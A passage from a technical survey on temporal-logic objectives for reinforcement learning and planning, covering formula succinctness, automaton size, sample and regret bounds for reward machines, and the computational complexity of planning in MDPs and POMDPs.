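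The mirror-image condition, that the first word appears again later, has a short PPLTL formula but no short LTLf formula. *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (2020) describes how to reverse an LTLf formula by replacing each operator with its past counterpart, so that X becomes Y and U becomes S. The new formula holds of a sequence exactly when the original holds of the same sequence read backwards. Reversing the short LTLf formula for the original condition therefore gives a short PPLTL formula for the mirror image. If the mirror image also had a short LTLf formula, reversing that would give a short PPLTL formula for the original condition, and no such formula exists.

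The lengths differ because, from any point in a sequence, an LTLf formula can refer only forward and a PPLTL formula only backward. An LTLf formula can move forward to an earlier copy of the final word and compare each bit with the final word, which is still ahead. A PPLTL formula starts at the end, and once it has moved back to the earlier copy, it can no longer refer to the final word. It therefore has to handle each of the 2ⁿ possible words separately. If the copy has to match the first word instead, the PPLTL formula can compare the two directly, and the LTLf formula has to handle each possible word separately.

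LTL and PPLTL+ are incomparable too. A deterministic automaton for a PPLTL+ formula needs to track only the truth values of its past formulas, so again it has at most 2ᵐ + 1 states. A PPLTL+ formula for "the queried word appeared earlier" therefore needs at least 2ⁿ distinct subformulas, whereas the size of the LTL formula is proportional to n.

The infinite objective "the first word appears again at some point" shows the opposite gap. PPLTL+ can express it with ∃ and the short past formula above, but LTL cannot express it as briefly. Consider trajectories in which no label holds after some step. One can evaluate an LTL formula on such a trajectory from right to left, because the truth value of every subformula is fixed on the empty tail, and the values at each earlier step depend only on the labels there and on the values one step later. If the formula has m distinct subformulas, a deterministic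 automaton with 2ᵐ states could therefore read the trajectory backwards and determine whether the formula is true. Read backwards, the objective is that the final word appeared earlier, and a deterministic automaton needs 2^(2ⁿ) states to check this. So m must be at least 2ⁿ.

The complexity results of Aminof and colleagues also imply that no fast translation from LTL to PPLTL+ can keep formulas short. Constructing a controller that meets its specification in a hostile environment takes exponential time for PPLTL+ and double-exponential time for LTL. With such a translation, exponential time would be enough for LTL too.

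### Counting to a hundred

Finitary objectives, which are the learnable ones, can also vary greatly in length depending on how they are written. Yang and colleagues give the example "*a* holds for two steps", which is *a* ∧ X*a* in LTL. Written the same way, "*a* holds for 100 steps" has 100 conjuncts and 4,950 copies of X. Nesting the formula as *a* ∧ X(*a* ∧ X(*a* ∧ …)) reduces the copies of X to 99.

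An LTL formula for this objective needs at least 99 nested operators. By the same fact about repeated blocks, a formula with a nesting depth below 99 has the same truth value on a sequence where *a* holds for exactly 99 steps as on one where it holds for exactly 100, but only the second sequence satisfies the objective.

Some timed logics attach a number to each operator to limit its range in time. *One-Pass and Tree-Shaped Tableau Systems for TPTL and TPTLb+Past* (2018) describes one developed for planning problems with timelines. In such a logic, the objective becomes G≤99 *a*, "*a* holds now and for the next 99 steps". Going from 100 steps to a million adds four digits to the bound, whereas the LTL formula needs a million conjuncts. The saving is exponential because the number of digits grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

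The bounded notation does not make the automaton smaller. A deterministic automaton for the 100-step objective needs 102 states: one for each number of steps taken so far, from 0 to 99, one for success and one for failure. For a million steps, it needs 1,000,002 states. The automaton's size therefore grows exponentially with the number of decimal digits in the bound.

### Formulas that look both ways

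LTL with past, often written pLTL, allows past and future operators in the same formula. It is no more expressive than LTL because the past operators can be eliminated using a theorem of Gabbay, as the survey *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) explains. However, eliminating them can make the formula exponentially longer. For example, pLTL can express "the first word appears again at some point" by putting the short past formula after an F, while every LTL formula for this property has at least 2ⁿ distinct subformulas.

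The exponential is only a lower bound on the growth. Markey published a lower and an upper bound for eliminating past operators in 2003, but Boker and colleagues report, after consulting him, that only the lower bound is correct. As of 2022, they knew of no elementary upper bound.

Past operators can also make a formula easier to read without making it exponentially shorter. Azzopardi, Lidell and Piterman (2024), in *A Direct Translation from LTL with Past to Deterministic Rabin Automata*, give the example "*p* holds exactly when *q* and *r* have both occurred". With past operators, this is

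G(*p* ↔ O*q* ∧ O*r*)

The paper claims that LTL has to describe the possible orders of events explicitly, and gives a formula with one case for *q* first and another for *r* first. With many events in place of two, listing the orders would make the formula enormous. But LTL can avoid this. Write φWψ for "φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never does". An equivalent LTL formula is

(¬*p* W *q*) ∧ (¬*p* W *r*) ∧ ((¬*q* W *p*) ∨ (¬*r* W *p*)) ∧ G(*p* → G*p*)

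The first two parts prevent *p* from holding too early. The third requires at least one of the two events not to occur before *p* first holds, so *p* cannot become true too late. The last part keeps *p* true from then on. With k events, this formula has about k parts of each kind, so its length is proportional to k.

*New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (Lidell and Piterman, 2026) translates pLTL formulas into automata without first eliminating the past operators. The first translation produces limit-deterministic Büchi automata, the type used in Bozkurt's reward scheme, which are deterministic after a final jump. The second turns these into deterministic parity automata, whose states carry numbers that determine acceptance. In both cases, the number of states is at most double-exponential in the size of the formula.

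Translating plain LTL already requires double-exponentially many states in the worst case, so adding past operators does not change the order of growth. Eliminating the past operators first would give a much weaker guarantee, because the formula could become exponentially longer and a double-exponential translation of it would then have a triple-exponential bound.

Each state in the first part of the new automaton is a formula that the rest of the sequence must satisfy. The automaton rewrites this formula after reading each step. For F *goal*, the formula stays the same until the goal appears and then becomes "true". Past operators complicate this because the rewritten formula applies only to the remaining steps and would lose information about earlier ones unless the construction preserved it.

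Lidell and Piterman store that information by switching between two versions of each past operator. For example, the formula X(*p* S *q*) requires that, at the next step, *q* has occurred and *p* has held ever since. If *q* holds at the current step, the next state uses a weak version of S, which is also true if *p* has held at every step so far. This is sufficient because the required *q* has already occurred. If *q* does not hold, the next state keeps the ordinary S, and *q* must occur at the next step.

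At some point, the automaton guesses which "until" subformulas will be true infinitely often and which "always" subformulas will be true from then on. It jumps to its deterministic part, which checks the guess.

For a formula with m distinct atomic and temporal subformulas, k of which begin with a past operator, at most 2^(2^(m+k)) formulas can serve as states in the first part. Lidell and Piterman note that an optimisation reduces this bound to 2^(2^m). In G(*p* ↔ O*q* ∧ O*r*), rewritten so that negations apply only to labels, m is 11 and k is 4, so the first bound has 9,865 digits and the second has 617. However, a deterministic automaton for this objective needs only five states. Four record which of *q* and *r* have occurred, and the fifth records a violation.

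The translations can also construct states on demand, so a program may never have to build the whole automaton. Earlier methods for translating pLTL into these two kinds of automata first had to construct a separate nondeterministic automaton. Lidell and Piterman have not yet implemented their translations, and they leave open whether the shorter formulas make up for the extra work of handling past operators.

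## Does a larger automaton require more data?

An automaton with four billion states strains a computer's memory, but it is less obvious whether a learner also needs more samples. The number of samples that the best possible algorithm needs depends on the function itself, so a clumsy description of an objective doesn't increase it. This leaves open whether an objective that requires a large automaton needs more data than a simple one, and how much data practical algorithms waste.

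The product MDP has |S||Q| states, where |S| is the number of environment states and |Q| is the number of automaton states. A learner that treats it as an ordinary environment therefore appears to need |Q| times as many samples.

### One transition informs every automaton state

Combining an environment that has 100 states and 4 actions with a 50-state automaton gives a product with 5,000 states and 20,000 state-action pairs. Each pair has its own distribution over next states, and a learner with no information about the product's structure has to estimate all 20,000 distributions.

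But the structure is simple. Write τ(q, L(s′)) for the state that the automaton moves to from q when it reads the labels of s′. Then

P×((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = τ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

The environment's part does not depend on q. The automaton's part is deterministic, so a learner that has the automaton can look it up. Only 400 unknown distributions remain, one for each pair of environment state and action. When a robot moves north and lands on a tile with a coffee machine, it can work out the result of the same move from each of the 50 automaton states.

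The plug-in argument for discounted reward, which relies on accurate averages of V\* over next states, survives this reuse of samples. The 50 averages that belong to one environment state and action all use the same n samples of s′, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of them separately. The only change is that the failure probability δ now has to cover 20,000 averages instead of 400. The number of samples for each environment state and action becomes

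n = 2γ² ln(2|S||A||Q|/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

For δ = 0.01, the logarithm rises from 11.3 to 15.2, so the 50-state automaton needs 35% more samples than an objective without memory, rather than 50 times as many. Remembering which five-bit words have appeared takes 4,294,967,296 states, but an automaton of that size only triples the bound.

### Counterfactual experience

Q-learning builds no model of the environment, but it can still reuse transitions. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this called counterfactual experience. After each real step, the algorithm computes the next machine state and the reward that would have followed from each machine state, and performs a Q-learning update for each.

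Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office, but it wanders into the office without any. With ordinary Q-learning on the product, the robot learns only that the office is a poor place to look for coffee. With counterfactual experience, it also learns how to get to the office once it has the coffee.

The synthetic transitions have the right probabilities, because the environment's transitions don't depend on the machine's state. The usual proof that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy therefore still applies, but it gives no bound on the number of samples.

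In the experiments, learning with counterfactual experience beat ordinary learning on the product in every domain. In one task, a simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps. With counterfactual experience, the robot learned to complete about nine laps, while the ordinary method was still no better than random after 30 million training steps.

Counterfactual experience helps only if a transition that earns no reward in one machine state would earn one in another. In a second task, the same robot had to run past four markers to a fifth, and the only large reward came at the end. A robot that reaches the last marker has already passed the others, so the machine is in the right state and the synthetic transitions add no new rewards. The method helped a little in this task, but unreliably.

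It also increases computation, since a 50-state machine requires 50 updates per step. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a computer can run these updates in parallel.

Learning a shared model can save far more data. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) presents QR-MaxRM, which keeps one set of counts for the environment and combines it with a known reward machine. On the four largest benchmarks, QR-MaxRM converged in 3,800 to 5,800 interactions. QRM, which is the same as counterfactual experience when the learner stores its values in a table, took 500,000 to 10 million. R-MaxRM is the fairest comparison for testing the effect of sharing, because it also builds a model but does not separate the environment from the machine. It took more than 100,000 interactions, at least 17 times as many as QR-MaxRM.

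### Regret bounds for reward machines

Most finite-sample results for reward machines bound the regret, which is the total reward a learner loses over T steps compared with the best policy. If the regret is at most C√T, the average loss per step is at most C/√T, which falls to ε after C²/ε² steps. Reducing the regret bound by a factor of √50 therefore reduces the number of steps by a factor of 50.

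*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) extends the group's 2023 bounds. It studies average reward in products where the agent can get from any state to any other. The algorithm keeps a confidence set for the environment's transition probabilities, combines it with the machine, and follows the policy that would do best under the most favourable probabilities in the set. UCRL2, a standard algorithm, does the same without using the structure of the product. For deterministic machines, the new regret bound is smaller than UCRL2's by a factor of at least √|Q|. With 50 machine states, this means 50 times fewer steps, which is also the ratio of 20,000 distributions to 400.

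When the machine's moves are random and unknown, as when a key needs several turns to open a door, part of the saving remains if the agent can see the machine's state. This is because the machine's moves depend on its own state and the labels, not on the full environment state. If three labels matter in each of 50 machine states, the learner has 150 extra distributions to estimate, for a total of 550. The regret bound is then of order D×√((|S|²|A| + |Q|²E)T), where D× is the diameter of the product and E is the largest number of labels that matter in any machine state. The machine's size now enters the bound directly, but in a separate term from the environment's size.

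Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, assume that the learner knows the probabilities of the machine's moves. In their warehouse example, an item is not ready for collection 20% of the time. The algorithm averages over such events exactly, so the environment's next state is the only thing it has to estimate. For episodes of H steps, the regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

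72ι√(|S||A|HT) + 2500H²|S|²|A|^(3/2)ι² + 4H√(Tι), where ι = ln(6|Q||S||A|T/δ)

All three terms depend on the automaton only through the logarithm ι. In the example with 100 environment states, a million steps and δ = 0.01, a 50-state automaton raises ι from 26.2 to 30.1, which increases the three terms by about 15%, 32% and 7%.

The constants are too large for the bound to predict actual regret. With H = 20, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about 200 trillion steps. In tests on warehouses of up to 5 by 5 cells, the algorithm still had lower regret than a standard method applied to the product, and the gap grew with the size of the warehouse.

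Lin and Zhang say that a standard algorithm on the product can have no regret bound better than order √(H|Q||S||A|T). This limit comes from worst-case environments with |S||Q| states, so it applies to analyses that cover all such environments, but it does not prove that the algorithm does badly on reward machines. Bourel and colleagues point out that the worst-case environments used for the corresponding average-reward bound cannot arise as the product of an environment and a reward machine.

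A further theorem of Lin and Zhang removes the automaton's size altogether. The learner explores without any objective, trying to visit every state that it can reach reasonably often, and estimates P. The resulting model is then accurate enough for any reward that depends on the history of an episode. The number of episodes is of order

|S|⁵|A|³H²G²/ε² + |S|⁴|A|H⁴G/ε

up to logarithms, where G is the largest possible total reward.

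Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 3 × 10¹⁶ episodes for 25 states, 4 actions, 66 steps, G = 1 and ε = 0.01, whereas the proof for continuous objectives involved 10¹³² histories. But the theorem assumes that the learner has a planner for history-dependent rewards, and planning may still require an enormous amount of computation.

### Longer memory, longer horizon

Memory can still increase the amount of data needed by making the task longer. The average-reward bounds contain D×, the longest expected trip in the product. In an example from Bourel and colleagues, the machine works like a dial with |Q| positions. The agent can turn it one position in either direction, but only in one of the environment's two states. If that state comes up once every ten steps on average, D× is about 11 steps for a dial with two positions and about 251 for one with 50.

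They also prove that no algorithm, even one that knows the machine, can keep its regret below order √(D×|S||A|T) in every product. This bound does not contain |Q|, but the proof requires D× to be at least |Q|(6 + 2 ln|S|/ln|A|), which is about 632 steps for 100 environment states, 4 actions and 50 machine states.

For deterministic machines, the upper bound can depend less on the time it takes to go round the dial. An error in P matters at each step only to the extent that the possible next states differ in value, and the dial can move only one position at a time. The main term of the bound therefore uses a local diameter, the travel time between product states whose machine states could come next. In the example this is at most about 21 steps, however large the dial is. Bourel and colleagues conclude that the improvement over UCRL2 can be as large as |Q|² in such cases. However, their bound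 also has a term of order D×√(T log T), which contains the full diameter. The example has only two environment states, so this term dominates when the dial is large, and the improvement is smaller than |Q|².

The diameter can also overstate the difficulty. If all 50 positions of the dial give the same rewards, a machine with one state defines the same objective, and the diameter falls from 251 steps to 10. It therefore makes sense to simplify a machine before calculating a bound from it.

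Under discounting, extra machine states do not lengthen the effective horizon, but a longer task may need a higher γ. Suppose the agent must complete 50 errands of ten steps each and gets a reward of 1 at the end. With γ = 0.9, that reward is worth about 10⁻²³ at the start, so every policy is nearly optimal and a guarantee of near-optimality is useless. Raising 1/(1 − γ) from 10 to 500 solves this problem, but it multiplies the general sample bound by 125,000 for the same permitted error. This increase comes from the length of the task, since a single goal 500 steps away calls for the same γ and its automaton has only two states.

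### When the automaton is hidden

Automaton size increases the amount of data needed much more if the learner has to discover the automaton. In a regular decision process, the next observation and the reward depend on the history through a finite automaton that the agent cannot see.

Ronca and De Giacomo (2021), in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, give the example of an agent that repeatedly crosses a grid with two rows and m columns. An enemy guards each column and occupies one of its two cells. The agent chooses a cell and earns a reward of 1 if it avoids the enemy. Each enemy has two possible probabilities of being in the first row, and all the enemies switch between them whenever the agent hits an enemy. The agent must therefore track its column and whether it has hit an even or odd number of enemies. This takes 2m automaton states, or 50 for 25 columns.

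Here the environment's behaviour depends on the automaton's state, so a transition from one automaton state may give no information about the others. The learner must also work out which histories lead to the same state. It cannot do this by studying each history separately, because each long history is too rare. If every enemy's probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6, no single 25-column history has a probability above about three in a million.

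The algorithm of Ronca and De Giacomo explores at random and builds an automaton one state at a time, merging histories that have similar continuations. It then plans in the resulting model. If the learner knows an upper bound n on the number of automaton states, the expected number of actions is of order

(|A|n|Σ| / (ρη)) · (1/μ² + n²|Σ|²|A|²R² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²))

up to logarithms. R is the largest reward, and Σ is the set of possible combinations of action, observation and reward. The remaining parameters describe how easily random exploration reveals the automaton:

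- ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of reaching a given automaton state within as many steps as there are states.
- η is the smallest non-zero probability of any observation.
- μ measures how much the probabilities of future events differ between the two automaton states that are hardest to tell apart.

With everything else fixed, the bound grows as n³, where n is the number of states, so doubling n multiplies it by up to eight. If the learner doesn't know an upper limit on n, it has to try increasingly large guesses, and the general bound contains a factor of n¹⁰, which is about 10¹⁷ for 50 states.

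Even this can understate the effect of size, because ρ may shrink exponentially as the automaton grows. For example, a lock with 20 states might advance when the agent presses the right one of four buttons and reset when it presses a wrong one. An agent pressing buttons at random has only a few chances in a trillion of reaching the last state within 20 steps. An agent that has the automaton can read the correct sequence from it.

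In *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*, Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024) consider a learner that has a fixed set of past data and cannot explore. They reduce the number of samples it needs when the environment is simple in language-theoretic terms.

Ronca and De Giacomo also prove that no algorithm can have a polynomial bound that leaves out any of their parameters, assuming that noisy parity functions are hard to learn. Learning such a function means finding which bits of an input determine an output that is sometimes wrong. But the theorem counts computation steps as well as actions. With unlimited computing time, a learner could test every set of bits against a modest number of examples. The proof that μ is necessary therefore shows that the learner needs more computation, but does not show that it needs more data.

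## What does planning cost when the environment is known?

Planning means computing a good policy from known transition probabilities. Because the agent doesn't have to learn these probabilities, F *goal* is no longer harder than discounted reward, and planning takes polynomial time for both. In the two environments with rare exits, a planner can tell from the probabilities which action leads to the goal, even if the exit probability is one in a billion. Planning takes much more computation when a short formula stands for a huge automaton, or when the agent cannot observe the current state.

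### Discounted reward

A planner can find V\* by linear programming, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Here it minimises Σₛ V(s) subject to

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a

V\* satisfies all these inequalities, and every other solution is at least as large in every state, so the minimum is V\*. An action is optimal if its inequality holds with equality at V\*. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 100 unknowns and 400 inequalities. General algorithms solve linear programs in time polynomial in the length of the input, which counts the digits of the rewards and probabilities.

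Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that this problem and its finite-horizon and average-cost versions are P-complete, meaning that they are as hard as any problem that can be solved in polynomial time. All three were already known to take polynomial time, but the result implies that adding processors is unlikely to speed them up dramatically. If each action has only one possible outcome, all three become easy to solve in parallel.

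Policy iteration, an older method, solves |S| linear equations to find the value of the current policy, switches each state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats until nothing changes. In *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* (2011), Ye proved that this method is strongly polynomial for any fixed γ, which means that the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the rewards and probabilities have. The same is true of the simplex method for linear programs if it uses Dantzig's rule, which here means changing one action at a time and always choosing the change with the largest immediate gain.

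For n states and m state-action pairs, Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, reduced Ye's bound for policy iteration by a factor of n, to the order of

(m / (1 − γ)) ln(n / (1 − γ))

rounds. With 100 states, 400 pairs and γ = 0.99, this is about 370,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

Ye's result needs γ to be fixed because the bound grows with 1/(1 − γ). Writing γ = 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ takes only about 50 binary digits, but 1/(1 − γ) is then about 10¹⁵. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that policy iteration can take exponentially many rounds when γ is part of the input, even if every action has only one possible outcome. For such environments, Post and Ye had shown in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*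 (2012) that the simplex method with Dantzig's rule takes at most on the order of n³m² log² n steps for every γ. General linear programming algorithms are polynomial in all these cases, but not strongly polynomial.

Value iteration starts with every value at 0 and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation. After k rounds it has found the best discounted reward over k steps, so the effective horizon limits the number of rounds needed. At γ = 0.99, 917 rounds bring every value within 0.01 of V\*.

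Finding an exactly optimal policy can take much longer. Suppose γ = ½ and the agent can either take a reward of 1 − 2⁻ᴮ now and nothing later, or move to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. The second option is worth 1, slightly more than the first, but value iteration ranks the first higher for B rounds. B is limited only by the number of digits used to write the reward, so the number of rounds can grow without adding states or actions. Feinberg and Huang (2013), in *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming*, prove that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

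These methods also work for a discounted reward machine, since its product with the environment is an ordinary discounted MDP.

### From an automaton to a policy

For an objective given as a deterministic automaton, the standard algorithm builds the product of the automaton and the environment, finds the end components in which the agent can satisfy the objective forever, and maximises the probability of reaching one of them.

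Suppose a robot must visit a charging dock infinitely often and never touch water. It starts in a hall. A ramp leads from the hall to the dock with probability 0.9 and otherwise into a pond. A path leads from the hall to a yard. From the yard, the robot can walk back to the hall or cross a plank, which leads to the dock with probability 0.95 and otherwise into the pond. The robot can stay at the dock forever, and it can climb out of the pond onto the dock.

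The automaton has three states. It moves to "charged", the marked state, when it reads *dock*, to "waiting" when it reads neither *dock* nor *water*, and to "dead" when it reads *water*, after which it stays there. The product has 4 × 3 = 12 states, though the robot can reach only a few of them. The product distinguishes a robot that went straight to the dock, in (dock, charged), from one that fell in the water first, in (dock, dead).

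To find the maximal end components, the planner splits the product into groups of states that can all reach one another. It deletes every action that might leave its group and every state with no actions left, then splits again until nothing changes. This leaves three components:

- (hall, waiting) and (yard, waiting), where the robot walks back and forth
- (dock, charged), where it stays at the dock
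- (dock, dead), where it also stays at the dock but has already failed

Only the second contains a marked state. The planner has not yet used any probabilities, only the list of possible transitions.

The last step is another linear program. Let x(s, q) be the best probability of reaching (dock, charged) from a product state. It is 1 at (dock, charged) itself and 0 in every "dead" state. Elsewhere it is the smallest non-negative solution of

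x(s, q) ≥ Σ P×((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) x(s′, q′) for every action a

The answer is 0.95 in both the hall and the yard. This is also the highest probability of satisfying the objective, because every trajectory settles in some end component with probability 1 and the robot can satisfy the objective only in the accepting one.

Choosing actions by these values alone can produce a policy that fails. In the yard, crossing the plank and walking back to the hall both lead to an average value of 0.95, so both look optimal, but a robot that always walks back never reaches the dock. The planner therefore has to choose actions that make progress as well as preserve the value. Inside an accepting component, the robot can keep taking the shortest route to a marked state.

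Other acceptance conditions change only the test for accepting components. For each pair in a Rabin condition, the planner deletes the states that may occur only finitely often, finds the end components of what remains, and checks whether any of them contains a state that must occur infinitely often. A parity condition numbers the states and accepts a run if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. If the highest number in a component is even, the component is accepting. Otherwise the planner deletes the states with that number and searches the rest for end components. Both procedures take time polynomial in the size of the product.

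Planning is harder when the objective is an arbitrary Boolean condition on which states the agent visits infinitely often. Suppose an agent can visit any of k rooms from a central hall, or stay in the hall. It can choose any set of rooms to visit infinitely often, so deciding whether it can satisfy the condition means deciding whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable, which is NP-complete.

### The same computation, measured by the formula

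Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved in 1995 that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete if the objective is an LTL formula. Some algorithm therefore solves it in double-exponential time, 2^(2^p(n)) for inputs of length n and some polynomial p, and it is as hard as any problem with such an algorithm. No single-exponential algorithm can exist, because some problems solvable in double-exponential time provably cannot be solved in single-exponential time. This result is unconditional, whereas the belief that NP-complete problems are hard depends on an unproven conjecture.

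If the agent has no choices, the environment is a Markov chain and the problem is only PSPACE-complete, as *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) restates. A program can therefore solve it using polynomial memory.

The results for automata and LTL can describe the same computation. For example, the formula G(X²⁰*check* → *a*), where X²⁰ stands for 20 copies of X, requires that whenever *check* holds at step 20 or later, *a* held 20 steps earlier. The formula has 24 symbols, but a deterministic automaton has to store the last 20 values of *a*, which takes at least 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. With 1,000 environment states, the product has about 1.05 billion states. With four actions, the linear program has up to 4.2 billion inequalities, and storing one eight-byte number per product state takes 8.4 gigabytes.

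If the input is the automaton, its million states are already written down, and the billion product states are just the number of environment states multiplied by the number of automaton states. But the number of product states grows exponentially with the length of the formula, which matters when the input is only the formula's 24 symbols. Adding ten more copies of X raises the number to about 1.07 trillion.

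The double exponential occurs with objectives such as "the queried word appeared earlier". With five-bit words and the same environment, the product could have up to 4.3 trillion states.

Planning time grows quickly only with the size of the formula. For a fixed formula, the automaton has a fixed size and planning takes time polynomial in the size of the environment.

### Why an automaton cannot guess freely

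When the product uses a smaller, nondeterministic automaton, the agent has to choose between the automaton's possible moves without knowing what will happen next.

Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin at every step. An automaton predicts each toss one step ahead and gets stuck if the prediction is wrong. It accepts every sequence, since for every sequence some run makes only correct predictions, so the objective is always satisfied and has value 1. In the product, however, the agent has to make the predictions. It eventually gets one wrong with probability 1, so the product has value 0.

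Errors of this kind can only make the best value in the product lower than the true best value, because an accepting run exists only if the trajectory satisfies the objective, as De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*.

Deterministic Büchi automata avoid the problem but cannot express all of LTL. Suppose one accepted exactly the sequences that satisfy F G *up*. After enough upright steps, it must visit a marked state. If the pendulum falls once, stays up until the automaton visits a marked state again, and repeats this forever, the automaton visits marked states infinitely often. It therefore accepts the sequence, even though the pendulum falls infinitely often. Deterministic automata with Rabin or parity conditions can express all of LTL.

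Limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which are deterministic after a final jump, offer another solution. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) traces them to Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, who built on work by Vardi. For F G *up*, such an automaton starts in "watching" and may jump at any time to "committed", which is marked. After the jump, a single fall leads to "dead". An agent in the product can wait to jump until it has reached an end component where it can keep the pendulum up forever. It knows which states can recur, so it does not have to predict individual events.

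The product of a limit-deterministic automaton with the environment can still have the wrong value. For example, if the automaton predicts only the first coin toss and accepts everything after a correct prediction, its product with the coin has value ½ instead of 1. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) therefore calls a limit-deterministic automaton "suitable" only if optimal control of the product gives an optimal policy for the original objective.

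In 2020, Hahn and colleagues turned that requirement into a definition that covers other automata. An automaton is good for MDPs if, in every finite MDP, the best value in the product equals the true best value. All deterministic automata qualify, as do suitable limit-deterministic ones and "good-for-games" automata, which can make every choice correctly from the past alone. Checking whether a Büchi automaton qualifies is PSPACE-hard, so designers usually rely on constructions that guarantee it.

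These automata can be much smaller than deterministic ones, and *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to shrink them further. But translating LTL into limit-deterministic automata still takes double-exponentially many states for some formulas.

### Equal power at unequal cost

PPLTL+ and LTL express the same objectives, but their worst-case complexity differs by an exponential. The clearest comparison comes from reactive synthesis, where an opponent replaces chance and the task is to find a strategy that satisfies the objective whatever the opponent does. Aminof and colleagues prove that synthesis is EXPTIME-complete for PPLTL+, so single-exponential time is enough. It is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL and LTLf+.

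One might expect the reason to be that LTL formulas are always shorter, but neither notation is always the shorter. Two objectives about n-bit words show how this fits together:

| Objective | Length in LTL | Length in PPLTL+ | States of a deterministic automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| The queried word appeared earlier | proportional to n | at least 2ⁿ | at least 2^(2ⁿ) |
| The first word appears again | at least 2ⁿ | about n | exponential in n |

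In the first row, the automaton is double-exponential in the length of the LTL formula but at most exponential in the length of the PPLTL+ formula, because the PPLTL+ formula is so long. In the second row, the LTL formula is the long one, and the automaton is only polynomial in its length, so this is an easy case for LTL.

A complexity class describes the hardest inputs of each length. Some short LTL formulas have automata of double-exponential size, but no short PPLTL+ formulas do. This does not rule out needlessly long LTL formulas for simple objectives.

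For the same reason, rewriting a difficult LTL formula in PPLTL+ does not make it easier to solve. The objective's smallest automaton stays the same, and the planner also has to read an exponentially longer formula. PPLTL+ benefits users who can state their objective briefly in it from the start.

How the notations rank in difficulty also depends on the problem. Model checking determines whether every possible behaviour of a finished system satisfies the objective. It is PSPACE-complete for LTL and PPLTL+ but EXPSPACE-complete for LTLf+, where it can require exponential memory. LTLf+ is no worse than LTL for synthesis but exponentially worse for model checking, because a small nondeterministic automaton is enough to model check LTL but may not exist for LTLf+.

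### Planning with LTLf+ and PPLTL+

De Giacomo and colleagues carry the same approach over to MDPs. They first translate each finite-sequence formula Φ into a deterministic finite automaton, then adapt it to the quantifier in front:

- For ∃Φ, the automaton stays forever in the first accepting state it reaches.
- For ∀Φ, they start from the automaton for ¬Φ, make its accepting states permanent, and mark all the other states instead.
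- For ∀∃Φ, they keep the automaton and only change how it accepts, so that it has to visit accepting states infinitely often.
- For ∃∀Φ, they make two copies. The automaton starts in the first and may jump to the second, where it fails as soon as it leaves the accepting states.

Only the last construction involves a guess. For ∃∀(*up*), it produces essentially the "watching" and "committed" automaton.

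The construction for "or" runs both automata side by side and accepts if either visits marked states infinitely often. Choosing one automaton at the start would take fewer states, but it can lose value. For example, if a coin toss decides whether *a* or *b* will hold forever, then ∃∀(*a*) ∨ ∃∀(*b*) has value 1, but an agent that must choose before the toss succeeds only half the time. The construction for "and" also runs both automata, and adds a bit that records which one must visit a marked state next. Its size is at most twice the product of the two automata's sizes.

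Every step keeps the automaton good for MDPs, so the usual end-component algorithm finds an optimal policy. For a formula of length m, the final automaton has at most 2^(2^O(m)) states for LTLf+ and 2^O(m) for PPLTL+. Planning for PPLTL+ therefore takes time single-exponential in the formula's length and polynomial in the environment's size.

The construction is also simpler for MDPs than for synthesis, because the environment behaves randomly instead of acting as an opponent. In synthesis, Aminof and colleagues have to solve a game whose winning condition is a Boolean combination of k parts. One of their methods tracks the order in which the parts last visited marked states, which multiplies the number of states by k · k!, or about 36 million for k = 10. For MDPs, the extra copies and bits multiply the number of states by at most 2¹⁹, or about 524,000. De Giacomo and colleagues had not implemented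 their method when they published it.

### When the agent cannot see the state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation that depends on the current state. Two states may produce the same observation, such as two rooms that look the same, so the agent has to base its actions on the whole history of observations.

The effective horizon still makes discounted planning possible. At γ = 0.9, ignoring everything after 66 steps changes the value by at most 0.01, so a planner can in principle work backwards through the finitely many histories of that length. With four actions and five observations, there are about 7 × 10⁸⁵ such histories.

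This enormous number reflects how hard the problem is. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finite-horizon planning is PSPACE-complete with partial observations and NP-complete with no observations. They also showed that unlimited computation beforehand would probably not help, since even carrying out an optimal policy may require more than polynomial time and memory.

Without a discount factor, the problem has no general algorithm. Suppose the agent sees nothing and must reach a goal with probability above ½. Its policy is a sequence of actions, and a classical result on probabilistic automata implies that no program can always decide whether a good enough sequence exists. A program that tries longer and longer sequences will eventually find one if it exists, but it has no general rule for when to stop if none does. Discounting provides a stopping point, as it did for the learner.

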